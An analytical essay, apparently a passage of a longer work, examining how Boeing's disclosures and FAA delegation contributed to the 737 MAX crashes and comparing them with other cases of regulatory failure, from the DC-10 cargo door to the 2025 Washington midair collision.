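On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and within six minutes the aircraft had crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA had circulated the emergency procedure after the Lion Air crash, and the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. Pilots must then move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed and the error in the stabiliser's position increase. The crew had left the engines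 near take-off power and were flying very fast. They could not turn the wheel, and when they reconnected the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce these forces on the wheel.

The Lion Air captain and first officer each had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500, though his first officer had only 207. Some early commentary blamed the pilots, and better-trained crews might have saved both aircraft, as another Lion Air crew had done, with help, the evening before the first crash. But Boeing sold the MAX around the world, and it assumed in its safety case that an average crew anywhere would respond correctly in four seconds, with several alarms sounding at once. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced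 the stabiliser's movement but not the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting record a decision to present MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system rather than a new one, so that the agency would not ask for more pilot training. The Transportation Department's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, obtained the minutes, and The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes the audit in detail. In its earliest meetings with the FAA, Boeing presented the system "briefly with limited details". It did not give the agency its formal risk assessments for MCAS until November 2016 and January 2017, a few months before the FAA certified the plane. FAA managers told the auditors that it was not unusual for manufacturers to finish such work late.

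Boeing never submitted two of the most important documents. One was the revised hazard assessment with the ten-second threshold. The other was an analysis that rated the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic, but acceptable because it was so unlikely. Boeing treated that analysis as internal, and the rules did not require Boeing to submit it.

FAA pilots who test-flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff but minimised its importance. However, the people who most needed to know about the change were unaware of it. The FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment told the auditors that he had not known about the increase when he recommended handing the system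 to Boeing's own approval unit. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, whom a jury later acquitted of fraud, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed thought that the software still had its original limits.

Paperwork made this worse. The MAX was an amended version of an older 737, so many of its certification documents were revisions of earlier ones, and Boeing's description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. Boeing did not update the certification plans to show that MCAS now worked at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team concluded that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that its separate groups each had only part of the information. The team thought FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded an issue paper, the document the agency uses to settle a novel question. They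 would then probably have discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots normally use to raise or lower the nose.

That judgement came after two crashes, when everyone knew where to look. The FAA's own detailed analysis of MCAS, carried out in January 2019 after the first crash but before the second, is more persuasive evidence. Several FAA certification engineers said this was the first time anyone had shown them a complete account of the system. According to Gates, the draft analysis concluded that an independent reviewer could not have learned how MCAS worked from Boeing's safety assessment. This counts against Downer's view that outsiders can judge only the engineers, at least for this system, because the weak point was simple enough for an outsider to understand. A Boeing engineer had asked colleagues in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the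 failure of a single sensor, and nobody passed the question on to the FAA. Boeing's engineers did know the system best, as the case for industry predicts, but their knowledge did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

There is little evidence that FAA managers overruled their own engineers on MCAS. *Delegated to Boeing* reports that several FAA technical experts said managers had prodded them to work faster, and the Inspector General found a culture in the FAA's Boeing office "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules". Neither finding shows that a manager rejected a specialist's conclusion about the software. In the clearest example of overruling on the MAX, FAA specialists warned that fragments from a bursting engine could cut the rudder cables, but managers accepted Boeing's argument that it was too late to change the design. That episode supports a charge of favouritism,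 though the cables played no part in either crash.

### How much the FAA delegated

Commentators quote very different figures for how much of the MAX Boeing itself approved, mostly because the figures refer to different dates. The table gives the number of certification plans for the MAX.

| When | Plans delegated to Boeing | Share | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35 of 93 | 38% | Special Committee |
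| Late 2013 | 28 of 87 | 32% | Inspector General |
| Late 2016 | 79 of 91 | 87% | Inspector General |
| March 2017 | 91 of 91 | 100% | Inspector General |

The top row comes from the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. The Joint Authorities team's estimate of about 40 percent at the outset agrees with that row. The totals vary slightly, perhaps because the FAA and Boeing revised the list as they went along.

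The widely cited figure of 96 percent appears to come from a July 2019 *New York Times* article, in which an FAA official said that by 2018 the agency was letting Boeing certify 96 percent of its own work. That figure describes Boeing's work in general, a year after the MAX received its certificate, so it is not comparable with the figures for the MAX. The MAX figure is higher, since the FAA had delegated every plan by the end.

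None of these percentages measures how important the delegated work was. The Special Committee stresses that the FAA kept the flight control system, including MCAS, through several years of design review before delegating it to Boeing. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated the flight-control and stabiliser plans that covered MCAS. Boeing's formal risk assessments began to arrive at about the same time, so the FAA had little to examine during the years it kept the work.

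The FAA would have struggled to oversee Boeing even if it had received every document. Its Boeing office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee about 1,500 people in Boeing's approval unit. This left two technical staff for each Boeing airliner programme, and some of them were new to the work. Boeing's procedures also required unit members to try to resolve a difficulty inside the company before taking it to FAA experts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team thought that the FAA had not been involved enough to judge Boeing's proposals for MCAS, and that more involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The team did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself.

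### The decision to keep flying

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself. It did not mention MCAS. Many pilots first heard of the software a few days later, from a Boeing notice to airlines.

FAA staff finished a risk assessment of the whole fleet on 3 December. They estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected within months.

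This looks indefensible at first, but the estimate covered a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over several decades. Suppose that they would each fly for 45 years and that the risk is spread evenly. Fifteen crashes then means one for every 14,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 MAXs were in service, and between 3 December and 10 March they would have flown for about 100 aircraft-years in total. The chance of another crash in that time was therefore

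100 ÷ 14,400 ≈ 0.7 percent.

An official might reasonably have accepted a risk of less than one percent for three months, although that is still high for an event that could kill more than 150 people.

The estimate's main weakness was its assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the November directive correctly when MCAS misfired. At the time, the FAA knew of two flights on which MCAS had misfired. One had crashed, and the other had survived with help from a third pilot. Two flights are a tiny sample, and neither crew had seen the directive. But if half of all crews had failed, the chance of another crash before 10 March would have been about 30 percent. The estimate repeated the mistake in Boeing's original safety case by relying on pilots to cope when nobody had tested whether they would.

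The FAA's January analysis of MCAS was still under management review when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. Managers then left it unfinished because they "considered it overtaken by events".

China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the crash, followed by the European Union on 12 March and Canada on 13 March. *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, records that the FAA grounded it a few hours after Canada. The FAA said that satellite data and evidence from the crash site now linked the two accidents. The agency that knew most about the aircraft acted after several that knew much less. The others may have been readier to act on a suspicion because none had a major manufacturer that would lose sales, and China and Europe had their own aircraft competing with the MAX. The Inspector General later found that the FAA broadly followed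 its usual process for assessing risk after the accidents, according to HSToday.

### The official investigations

At least eight official bodies investigated the MAX. They had different tasks and saw different evidence, which explains some of their disagreements.

| Body | Task | Access | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) | Explain the Lion Air crash | Flight recorders, wreckage, maintenance records | Design, US oversight, crew and maintenance all contributed |
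| Ethiopia's accident investigators (2022) | Explain the Ethiopian crash | Flight recorders, wreckage, airline records | MCAS caused the crash |
| NTSB (2019) | Assist both countries and advise the FAA | Flight recorders, Boeing's tests | Boeing's assumptions about pilots were unrealistic |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019) | Review the approval of the flight controls | Briefings, and two weeks with Boeing's certification files | The FAA knew too little about MCAS |
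| Special Committee (2020) | Review certification and suggest improvements, without finding fault | Briefings and interviews | The system works and needs adjustment |
| House committee (2020) | Investigate design and approval | About 600,000 pages of records, two dozen interviews, whistleblowers | Boeing concealed information and the FAA had become captured |
| Senate committee (2020) | Investigate FAA safety oversight | Whistleblowers, FAA interviews | FAA leaders resisted scrutiny |
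| Inspector General (2020, 2021) | Audit the FAA's approval of the MAX | FAA and Boeing records, interviews | The FAA followed its process but misunderstood MCAS |

The two national reports differ most in how they treat the pilots. Indonesia directed much of its criticism at the design and approval of the flight deck, according to AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* (2019), but it also faulted the crew and the maintenance. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS and attributed the sensor's failure to electrical defects dating from manufacture. The American investigators objected that an impact, most likely with a bird, had damaged the sensor, and that the report neglected the crew's performance. Each government had a stake in the findings, since Ethiopia owns the airline and the United States had approved the aircraft. The two sides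 still agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to a false reading.

In September 2019, before either country had finished its investigation, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it called for better methods of checking what manufacturers assume about pilots, and for cockpit displays that make clear which failure to deal with first.

The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process gave the strongest official defence of delegation. The Secretary of Transportation had appointed its five members, all aviation experts. They found "good faith compliance efforts" by Boeing and the FAA, called delegation appropriate and effective, and warned that dismantling it could endanger the safety gains of recent decades. They pointed out that deaths on US airlines had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. That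 record is a good reason for caution about drastic change, but it cannot show that delegation produced the improvement, because training, technology and procedures also changed.

The committee was also poorly placed to detect concealment. It worked by friendly discussion, made no technical evaluation of the aircraft, and had instructions not to look for fault. Its report describes MCAS as an extension of an older trim system that had flown safely for 200 million hours, which is close to the description Boeing chose in 2013 to avoid attention. The Inspector General published the minutes that recorded this choice five months after the committee had finished. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Secretary the day after the report appeared. The Senate Commerce Committee published her letter in *Cantwell to Chao* (2020), under a headline saying that the report "Falls Short".

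The committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new certificate, rather than an amended one, would have made the MAX safer, and they all said no. The Joint Authorities team agreed that the FAA had properly applied the rule on modified aircraft, but thought the rule dealt better with individual changes than with their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew. These views are compatible, because retesting thousands of unchanged parts would not have exposed the problems with MCAS, but a requirement to examine how the changes worked together might have.

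The House report, written by Democratic staff, is the harshest of the American accounts and attributes the crashes partly to regulatory capture. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, however, the committee's senior Republicans say the Inspector General's timeline shows that the FAA followed its process, based on assumptions that now need another look. A Senate Commerce Committee inquiry, ordered by the committee's Republican chairman, also criticized the agency, concluding that FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review. If so, that review may understate what the agency did wrong.

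The Inspector General's reports are probably the best starting point. DOT OIG (2020) is a timeline without recommendations. Both parties in Congress had asked for this kind of work. The 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the established process had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and that Boeing's approval staff were not independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

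According to almost every account, Boeing and the FAA largely followed the certification process. The Special Committee counted this in their favour, but the House committee took it as proof that the process was broken, because two aircraft that complied with the rules had crashed within five months.

### Three readings

People who cite the MAX in arguments about regulation usually mean that delegation failed, that government failed, or that one company deceived its regulator.

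The case against delegation is that Boeing employees made official findings about a system their employer wanted to keep inconspicuous. The FAA passed the MCAS safety documents to Boeing's unit, which was not independent enough. Many of the unit's engineers had already told auditors that managers put undue pressure on them. Delegation may also have done indirect harm, because an agency that does little of the technical work loses the knowledge it needs to ask good questions. The Joint Authorities team suspected that this had happened in the FAA's Boeing office.

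But the FAA, not Boeing's delegates, made several of the decisions that mattered most. FAA officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual and decided that pilots did not need simulator training. The four-second reaction time came from FAA guidance. If government employees had made every finding on the MAX using the same guidance and incomplete documents, they might well have approved it.

Those facts support the view that government failed, as does the FAA's conduct after the first crash. Its engineers understood MCAS by January 2019, yet the FAA let the aircraft fly until other countries had grounded it. Neither delegation nor Boeing's earlier secrecy explains that delay. The House committee's explanation is capture, and the dispute over the rudder cables is consistent with it. Ignorance explains the approval of MCAS at least as well, because a regulator can approve a system it doesn't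 understand without favouring the company. It is also hard to conclude from these failures that industry should be the primary regulator, because the FAA's main errors were believing Boeing's description of the system and trusting its assumption about pilots.

Deception has the most direct documentary support. The 2013 minutes record the plan and the motive, and Boeing withheld the analyses that would have caused alarm. Steven Bradbury, the Transportation Department's general counsel, wrote in response to the audit that certification "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers". He was defending the FAA, but that reliance is also a defect in the system. According to the Inspector General, the agency depends on the manufacturer to say which changes are significant. An agency with no delegates would have the same problem if it relied on the company to tell it where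 to look.

Deception is only part of the explanation. Boeing told the FAA's test pilots about the expanded version of MCAS, but the FAA failed to tell its own engineers. The ten-second threshold mattered only because the agency had accepted an unproven assumption about reaction times for half a century. Some people at Boeing also seem to have honestly misjudged the danger. An executive who expected two crashes and a worldwide grounding would probably not have risked them to save money on simulator training.

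The evidence therefore fits a combination of explanations better than any single one. Boeing kept important facts from the FAA's specialists, and the FAA had organised its work in a way that made anyone there unlikely to notice. Delegation made this easier because most of the people who knew the aircraft in detail worked for Boeing, even when they were acting for the government.

One aircraft cannot show how often any of this happens. People study the MAX because it crashed, and there would be no accident report if an engineer had caught a fatal flaw in time, whether that engineer was a delegate or a government employee. Boeing used the same approval unit on the 787, and the FAA's critics and defenders disagree about what would have happened to either aircraft under direct government certification. European regulators also accepted the MAX in 2017, but they relied largely on the FAA's work,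 so their approval was not an independent test.

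## Other aircraft failures and what they show about regulators and manufacturers

The MAX crashes began with a flaw that the FAA's specialists did not know about, but ignorance does not explain every accident in which the agency had a part. In 1972 the FAA knew that a cargo door on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 could burst open in flight, and its head chose not to order a repair. In 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided in airspace that the FAA ran. Such cases help distinguish a regulator's lack of knowledge from its failure to act on what it knows.

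### The DC-10 cargo door

Most airliner doors close from the inside like plugs, so cabin pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, which left more room for cargo but meant only its latches held it against the pressure. If the latches gave way at altitude, the air in the hold would escape at once while the passenger cabin above stayed pressurised. The cabin floor, which carried the cables connecting the cockpit to the tail controls, would then buckle downwards.

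A DC-10 door blew off during certification tests in 1970, and the FAA ordered McDonnell Douglas to correct the problem, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. On 12 June 1972, another came off an American Airlines flight near Windsor, Ontario, at about 11,750 feet, and part of the floor failed. The crew lost much of their control over the tail but landed in Detroit, and everyone survived. The NTSB's *AIRCRAFT ACCIDENT REPORT. AMERICAN AIRLINES, INC. MCDONNELL DOUGLAS DC-10-10, N103AA NEAR WINDSOR* concluded that the latches had not engaged properly before departure and that the design let the door look closed when it was not. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* explains that a baggage handler had forced the handle shut and bent a tube in the mechanism.

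The NTSB recommended a lock that could not close over unfastened latches, and a cabin floor that could survive a sudden loss of pressure in the hold. Neither became a legal requirement. The FAA drafted an airworthiness directive but did not release it, according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*. Instead, the agency's head, John Shaffer, made what people usually call a gentleman's agreement with Jackson McGowen, who ran McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division. The company would send airlines service bulletins, which are a manufacturer's own recommendations, but would itself treat them as mandatory. The bulletin on the bent tube did not carry the "alert" label that manufacturers use for urgent matters.

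At the time the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as to keep it safe. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article, presents the agreement as Shaffer's attempt to do both, since a public directive would have given an advantage to Lockheed, which sold a rival airliner. (Congress removed the duty to promote aviation in 1996.)

Fifteen days after the Windsor accident, an engineer named Dan Applegate wrote a memo to his supervisor at Convair, the subcontractor that had designed and built the DC-10's fuselage and doors. He thought it "inevitable" that DC-10 cargo doors would come open during the next twenty years, and he expected this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass the warning to McDonnell Douglas, because they feared Convair would have to pay for the redesign.

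On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed onto the control cables, and the crash killed all 346 people on board, as many as died in the two MAX crashes combined. Factory records wrongly showed that workers had made one of the recommended changes to this aircraft. The FAA then made the repairs compulsory, and by December 1975 it had amended the order four times, according to its *Airworthiness Directives; MCDONNELL DOUGLAS DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975).

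This episode fits the theory of regulatory capture better than the approval of the MAX does. Investigators found little sign that FAA managers overruled their specialists on MCAS. In 1972, however, the agency had a directive ready, and Shaffer, its head, preferred an arrangement that the manufacturer had proposed. He may have expected a voluntary repair to be as quick as a compulsory one. But a directive would have set a deadline after which no airline could legally fly an unmodified aircraft, and the agreement left nobody in government responsible for checking that the repairs were made.

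The episode counts equally against relying on reputation and liability. The agreement spared McDonnell Douglas bad publicity, and Convair had a reason to keep quiet because it might have to pay for a repair. As later happened with MCAS, an engineer's doubts stayed inside the company.

### The Chicago crash and the 1980 review

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago lost its left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing. The crash killed 273 people and led to the grounding of 274 DC-10s worldwide, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The DC-10s returned to service because investigators traced the accident to maintenance. Mechanics had damaged the pylon while using a forklift to refit the engine.

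Continental Airlines used a similar method, and in the preceding months it had cracked the same part on two of its DC-10s. It repaired them without telling the FAA, because it regarded the cracks as maintenance damage that it did not have to report. A stricter design review might have produced a pylon that tolerated rough handling, but warning other airlines about the damage was a more direct way to prevent this accident. Either a manufacturer or an agency can pass on such warnings, but neither did it well in 1979.

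The crash prompted an outside review of how the FAA certifies aircraft, published as the National Research Council's *Improving Aircraft Safety* (1980). George Low, a former manager of the Apollo programme, chaired the committee. It accepted the FAA's use of company engineers as designees, but found that the agency's own technical competence had fallen behind the industry's. The Joint Authorities team reached much the same conclusion about the FAA's Boeing office in 2019. Either the FAA never fully acted on the warning, or a government agency finds it very hard to keep up with the firms it oversees even when it tries. The second possibility would favour industry as the primary regulator, or at least outside assessors that can pay industry salaries.

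### The 787 battery

The Boeing 787 was the first airliner to rely on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries for key systems. On 7 January 2013, one of these batteries caught fire in an empty Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery also failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan. Nobody died in either incident, but regulators grounded the fleet after the second.

In Boston, a short circuit inside one cell overheated it, and the heat spread to the neighbouring cells, which also failed. Boeing had assumed that a short circuit would make only the affected cell release gas, without a fire. Its safety assessment did not discuss this assumption or give engineering reasons for it, according to passages from the NTSB's final report reproduced in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a post to an engineers' mailing list. Boeing's authorised representatives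 and the FAA's certification engineers reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

The error in the resulting estimate was enormous. Deborah Hersman, who then chaired the NTSB, said in February 2013 that Boeing had expected a battery to emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, so the expected number of such events was at most

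100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01,

and there had been two. If Boeing's figure had been right and the failures were independent, the chance of two or more by then would have been about one in 20,000.

The NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing the battery to withstand the worst effects of a short circuit. It also blamed "the FAA's failure to identify this design deficiency" during certification, FlightGlobal reported. The NTSB sent 15 recommendations to the FAA, two to Boeing and one to the Japanese battery maker, according to AVweb's *NTSB Recommends Changes In Battery Certification*. A few months earlier, however, an internal FAA study had concluded that the agency had "effective processes in place" to find and correct such problems, Wings noted.

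In this case, Boeing's engineers seem to have believed their assumption, whereas the MAX investigation centered on a plan to keep a system inconspicuous. Government engineers missed the error too, so taking the review away from Boeing's representatives would probably not have helped by itself. The NTSB instead urged the FAA to seek technical advice from outside aviation. That recommendation makes sense only if some outsiders understood lithium-ion batteries better than the people certifying them. This is hard to reconcile with Downer's view that the regulator can do little more than judge the engineers' character.

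### The door plug

MCAS and the 787 battery were failures of design approval, so every aircraft built to the approved drawings had the flaw. In a production failure, the approved design may be sound, but the factory delivers an aircraft that does not match it. The type certificate is supposed to protect against design failures, and the production and airworthiness certificates against production failures.

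The accident of 5 January 2024 was mainly a production failure. A panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet shortly after leaving Portland, Oregon, according to ConsumerAffairs' *NTSB finds Boeing failures caused door plug blowout on 737 Max 9*. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it so that others could repair rivets, and somebody closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the blowout. WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols* reports that investigators never found out who had closed the plug.

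Boeing's procedures reserved the job of reinstalling the door plug for specialist technicians, but none was at work when it was done. Nobody had properly documented the work, so Boeing's quality inspectors did not know there was anything to inspect. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) therefore places most of the blame on the company rather than the worker. Boeing had agreed to adopt stricter safety practices in a 2015 settlement, but when it built this aircraft, its plan for doing so had been in place for only two years and was still under development.

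The FAA already knew that Boeing had "repetitive and systemic" problems with its records. It audited Boeing's manufacturing more than 50 times a year, but without clear standards for what the audits should cover. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the agency also routinely threw away inspection records after five years and did not always use past findings to plan new inspections. Discarding old findings makes it hard for an agency to tell a recurring fault from a new one.

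After the MAX crashes, the FAA had taken back the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. The government itself had therefore declared this aircraft fit to fly, so delegation of the final approval was not the problem here either. A final inspection could hardly have revealed four missing bolts behind a cabin wall. To discover that they were missing, an inspector would have needed a reliable record of the work or to be in the factory on the right day.

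Design and production are certified separately, but the line between them is less clear than that separation implies. Although the bolts would have held the plug, the NTSB recommended that Boeing redesign it and refit existing aircraft, according to FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*. The DC-10's cargo door had a similar weakness. It was safe if people handled it correctly, but nothing stopped an aircraft from taking off when they had not.

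### The UPS crash in Louisville

On 4 November 2025 a UPS freighter lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The three pilots and 12 people on the ground died. The aircraft was an MD-11, which McDonnell Douglas developed from the DC-10. The accident looked much like the one in Chicago, but this time the cause was metal fatigue. Aviation Week reported from an NTSB hearing in May 2026 that cracks had started in a lubrication channel inside a steel bearing at the rear of the pylon. The bearing spreads the load across two lugs that hold the engine to the wing, and when it fails the lugs can break too.

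Warnings about this part went back 45 years. In a 1980 bulletin, McDonnell Douglas called its failure a "safety of flight condition", according to Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator. Boeing, which inherited the MD-11 in 1997, sent operators a service letter about fractured bearings in 2008 and added information about a redesigned bearing in 2011, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026). But the letter stated that a failure would not endanger the flight. The Air Current noted that Boeing recommended the new bearing but did not require it. The NTSB pointed out that the letter also did not prohibit airlines from replacing a broken bearing with another of the old design.

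UPS reviewed the letters and decided it did not need to act. It argues that it relied on Boeing's assurances. Boeing had put a better inspection procedure in the maintenance manual but never added it to the federally approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory. The firm that maintained the aircraft says UPS asked its mechanics to look for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports these competing accounts, which all come from companies with a reason to blame someone else.

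Boeing also persuaded the FAA to extend the interval between required inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260, so that airlines could combine several large maintenance jobs. Boeing had by then received reports of seven flawed bearings. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* puts the crashed aircraft's total at about 21,000 flights, so the old interval would have required an inspection before the accident. That inspection might not have found the cracks, because the bearing sits deep inside the pylon and mechanics have to remove the engine to examine it closely.

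Operators had reported nine similar failures before the UPS cargo crash, and Boeing formally reviewed only two of them, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. Boeing's mistaken analysis of a 2002 incident had made the later ones look harmless, and the FAA did not correct it. FAA officials testified that four reports spread over several years would not have been enough to show a trend, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*. Four failures of a part that helps keep an engine on the wing should be enough to prompt someone to ask what happens next, even if the FAA's answer would be reasonable for a minor part. Officials from both Boeing and the FAA conceded that they had misunderstood the risk.

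Some of the manufacturer's expertise was lost when it changed owners. Boeing knew more about MD-11 bearings than UPS or the FAA did, but the company that designed the pylon appears to have understood the danger better in 1980. UPS and the FAA then relied on Boeing's judgement, so nobody at the three organisations challenged its bad analysis. Guzzetti thinks all three share the blame with the maintenance firm. In July 2026 the NTSB was still months away from its final report, so any division of responsibility is provisional.

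### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. No manufacturer was at fault. The FAA had drawn the helicopter route, employed the air traffic controllers and collected the safety data.

A helicopter flying along the eastern bank of the Potomac at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner approaching runway 33. Investigators analysed 523 helicopter flights near the site and found that 260 exceeded the height limit at some point, partly because the permitted error in an ordinary altimeter was too large for such a low ceiling. The collision happened at about 278 feet. The Army had not made sure that its pilots understood the altimeter problem. Its crew had told the controller that they could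 see the jet, but they failed to avoid it.

After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing that part of the route. Their superiors did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The controllers then asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on pilots' charts. The FAA refused, saying that the term "hotspots" applies to movements on the ground. Homendy (2026), the NTSB chairwoman, described these events to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. She added that the FAA could not produce any record of the annual route reviews that its own rules required.

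The agency also had software to flag risky encounters. It generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision, though pilots and controllers had reported several close calls. The reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule. In 2023 the regional radar centre asked for fewer arrivals per hour, and its manager later said the request was not passed further up because it was "too political".

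The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts the FAA first in its statement of probable cause, citing the agency's placement of the route and its failure to review that route or act on recommendations. A person who distrusts government could fairly cite this as proof that an agency with all the relevant information and no shareholders can still do nothing.

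But in this case the FAA was supervising a service it ran itself. In 2004 it had set up an internal office to oversee air traffic control independently, yet the office and the controllers' managers both answered to the same administrator. Some staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. The collision is therefore stronger evidence against letting any operator, public or private, supervise itself than against government supervision of private firms. Within six weeks of the accident, the NTSB, a separate government body with no stake in keeping the route open, called for closing it whenever aircraft were using that runway. The FAA went further and removed the section from its charts. However, the NTSB can only make recommendations, and the FAA had not carried out some of the earlier ones.

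### Who knew, and who failed to act

| Case | Who set the standard | Who checked | Who had the warning | Who failed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 cargo door, 1972–74 | FAA | McDonnell Douglas and the FAA | McDonnell Douglas, Convair and the FAA | All three |
| DC-10 engine mount, 1979 | FAA for the rules, McDonnell Douglas for the recommended procedure | The airlines, under FAA oversight | Continental and McDonnell Douglas | Both, and the FAA did not detect the improper maintenance |
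| 787 battery, 2013 | FAA | Boeing's representatives and FAA engineers | Apparently nobody involved in the approval | Both sets of reviewers missed the flaw |
| Door plug, 2024 | FAA for the design and quality rules, Boeing for factory procedures | Boeing's inspectors, with FAA audits | Boeing and the FAA, about poor records | Both |
| UPS MD-11, 2025 (provisional) | FAA, largely on Boeing's advice | UPS and its maintenance firm | Boeing and UPS, and the FAA in part | Boeing, UPS and the FAA |
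| Washington collision, 2025 | FAA | FAA | FAA managers and controllers | FAA managers, and the Army, which did not monitor its own flights |

The FAA appears in the last column of every row, and a manufacturer appears in all but one. The FAA has some responsibility for everything that flies in the United States, so almost any accident there will expose something it could have done. Its more frequent appearance therefore doesn't show that it is the worse of the two.

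A similar problem affects any attempt to compare the two from accidents alone. A dangerous flaw has to get past both the manufacturer and the regulator before it can hurt anyone. Suppose that the manufacturer finds 99 percent of dangerous flaws and the regulator finds half of the rest. The share that escapes is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005,

or five in a thousand. Now suppose that the manufacturer finds only half and the regulator finds 99 percent of what remains. Five in a thousand escape again. In both cases every accident report would truthfully blame both parties, and a reader would have no way to tell that one of them was doing nearly all the work.

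Accidents can also mislead people about delegation. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous flaws, 900 in work the FAA has delegated and 100 in work it has kept, and that company and government reviewers each catch 95 percent. If every missed flaw causes an accident, delegated work will account for 45 of the 50 accidents, even though the company's reviewers are as good as the government's. If the FAA keeps the most difficult work, its reviewers could look worse than the company's even if they are better. This is selection bias, because the cases that reach investigators are not a representative sample of all the cases the reviewers handled.

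Warnings found after a crash need the same caution. Investigators search the files for anyone who predicted the crash, and in a large organisation they will often find someone. They rarely count the equally worried memos about parts that never failed. The more often such letters precede serious trouble, the more damning Boeing's 2011 letter about the MD-11 is. The DC-10 door is a stronger example because Applegate's warning was credible without hindsight, since two doors had already blown off, one of them in flight.

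One way to reduce the bias is to count near misses as well as accidents. Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar recorded helicopters on two routes near the Washington airport coming within 1,000 feet of an airliner 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. A study limited to collisions would have had no data from those routes until the crash that killed 67 people. The count has to be automatic because pilots don't report every close call. They filed only 85 reports of close calls with helicopters there between February 2020 and October 2024, about 18 a year, and the Army brigade that flew the helicopter in the crash had no reports of near collisions.

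Aircraft design has nothing like radar to count the flaws that engineers catch in time. The engineers know how often they catch them, and how often a manager tells them not to correct a bad assumption.

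## What engineers and inspectors say about pressure

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees in its ODA unit, who make official safety findings for the agency. Of those who replied, 39 percent had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reports that Boeing had left them out of the records it formally gave to Congress, and that the survey covered staff on a range of airliners, not the MAX in particular.

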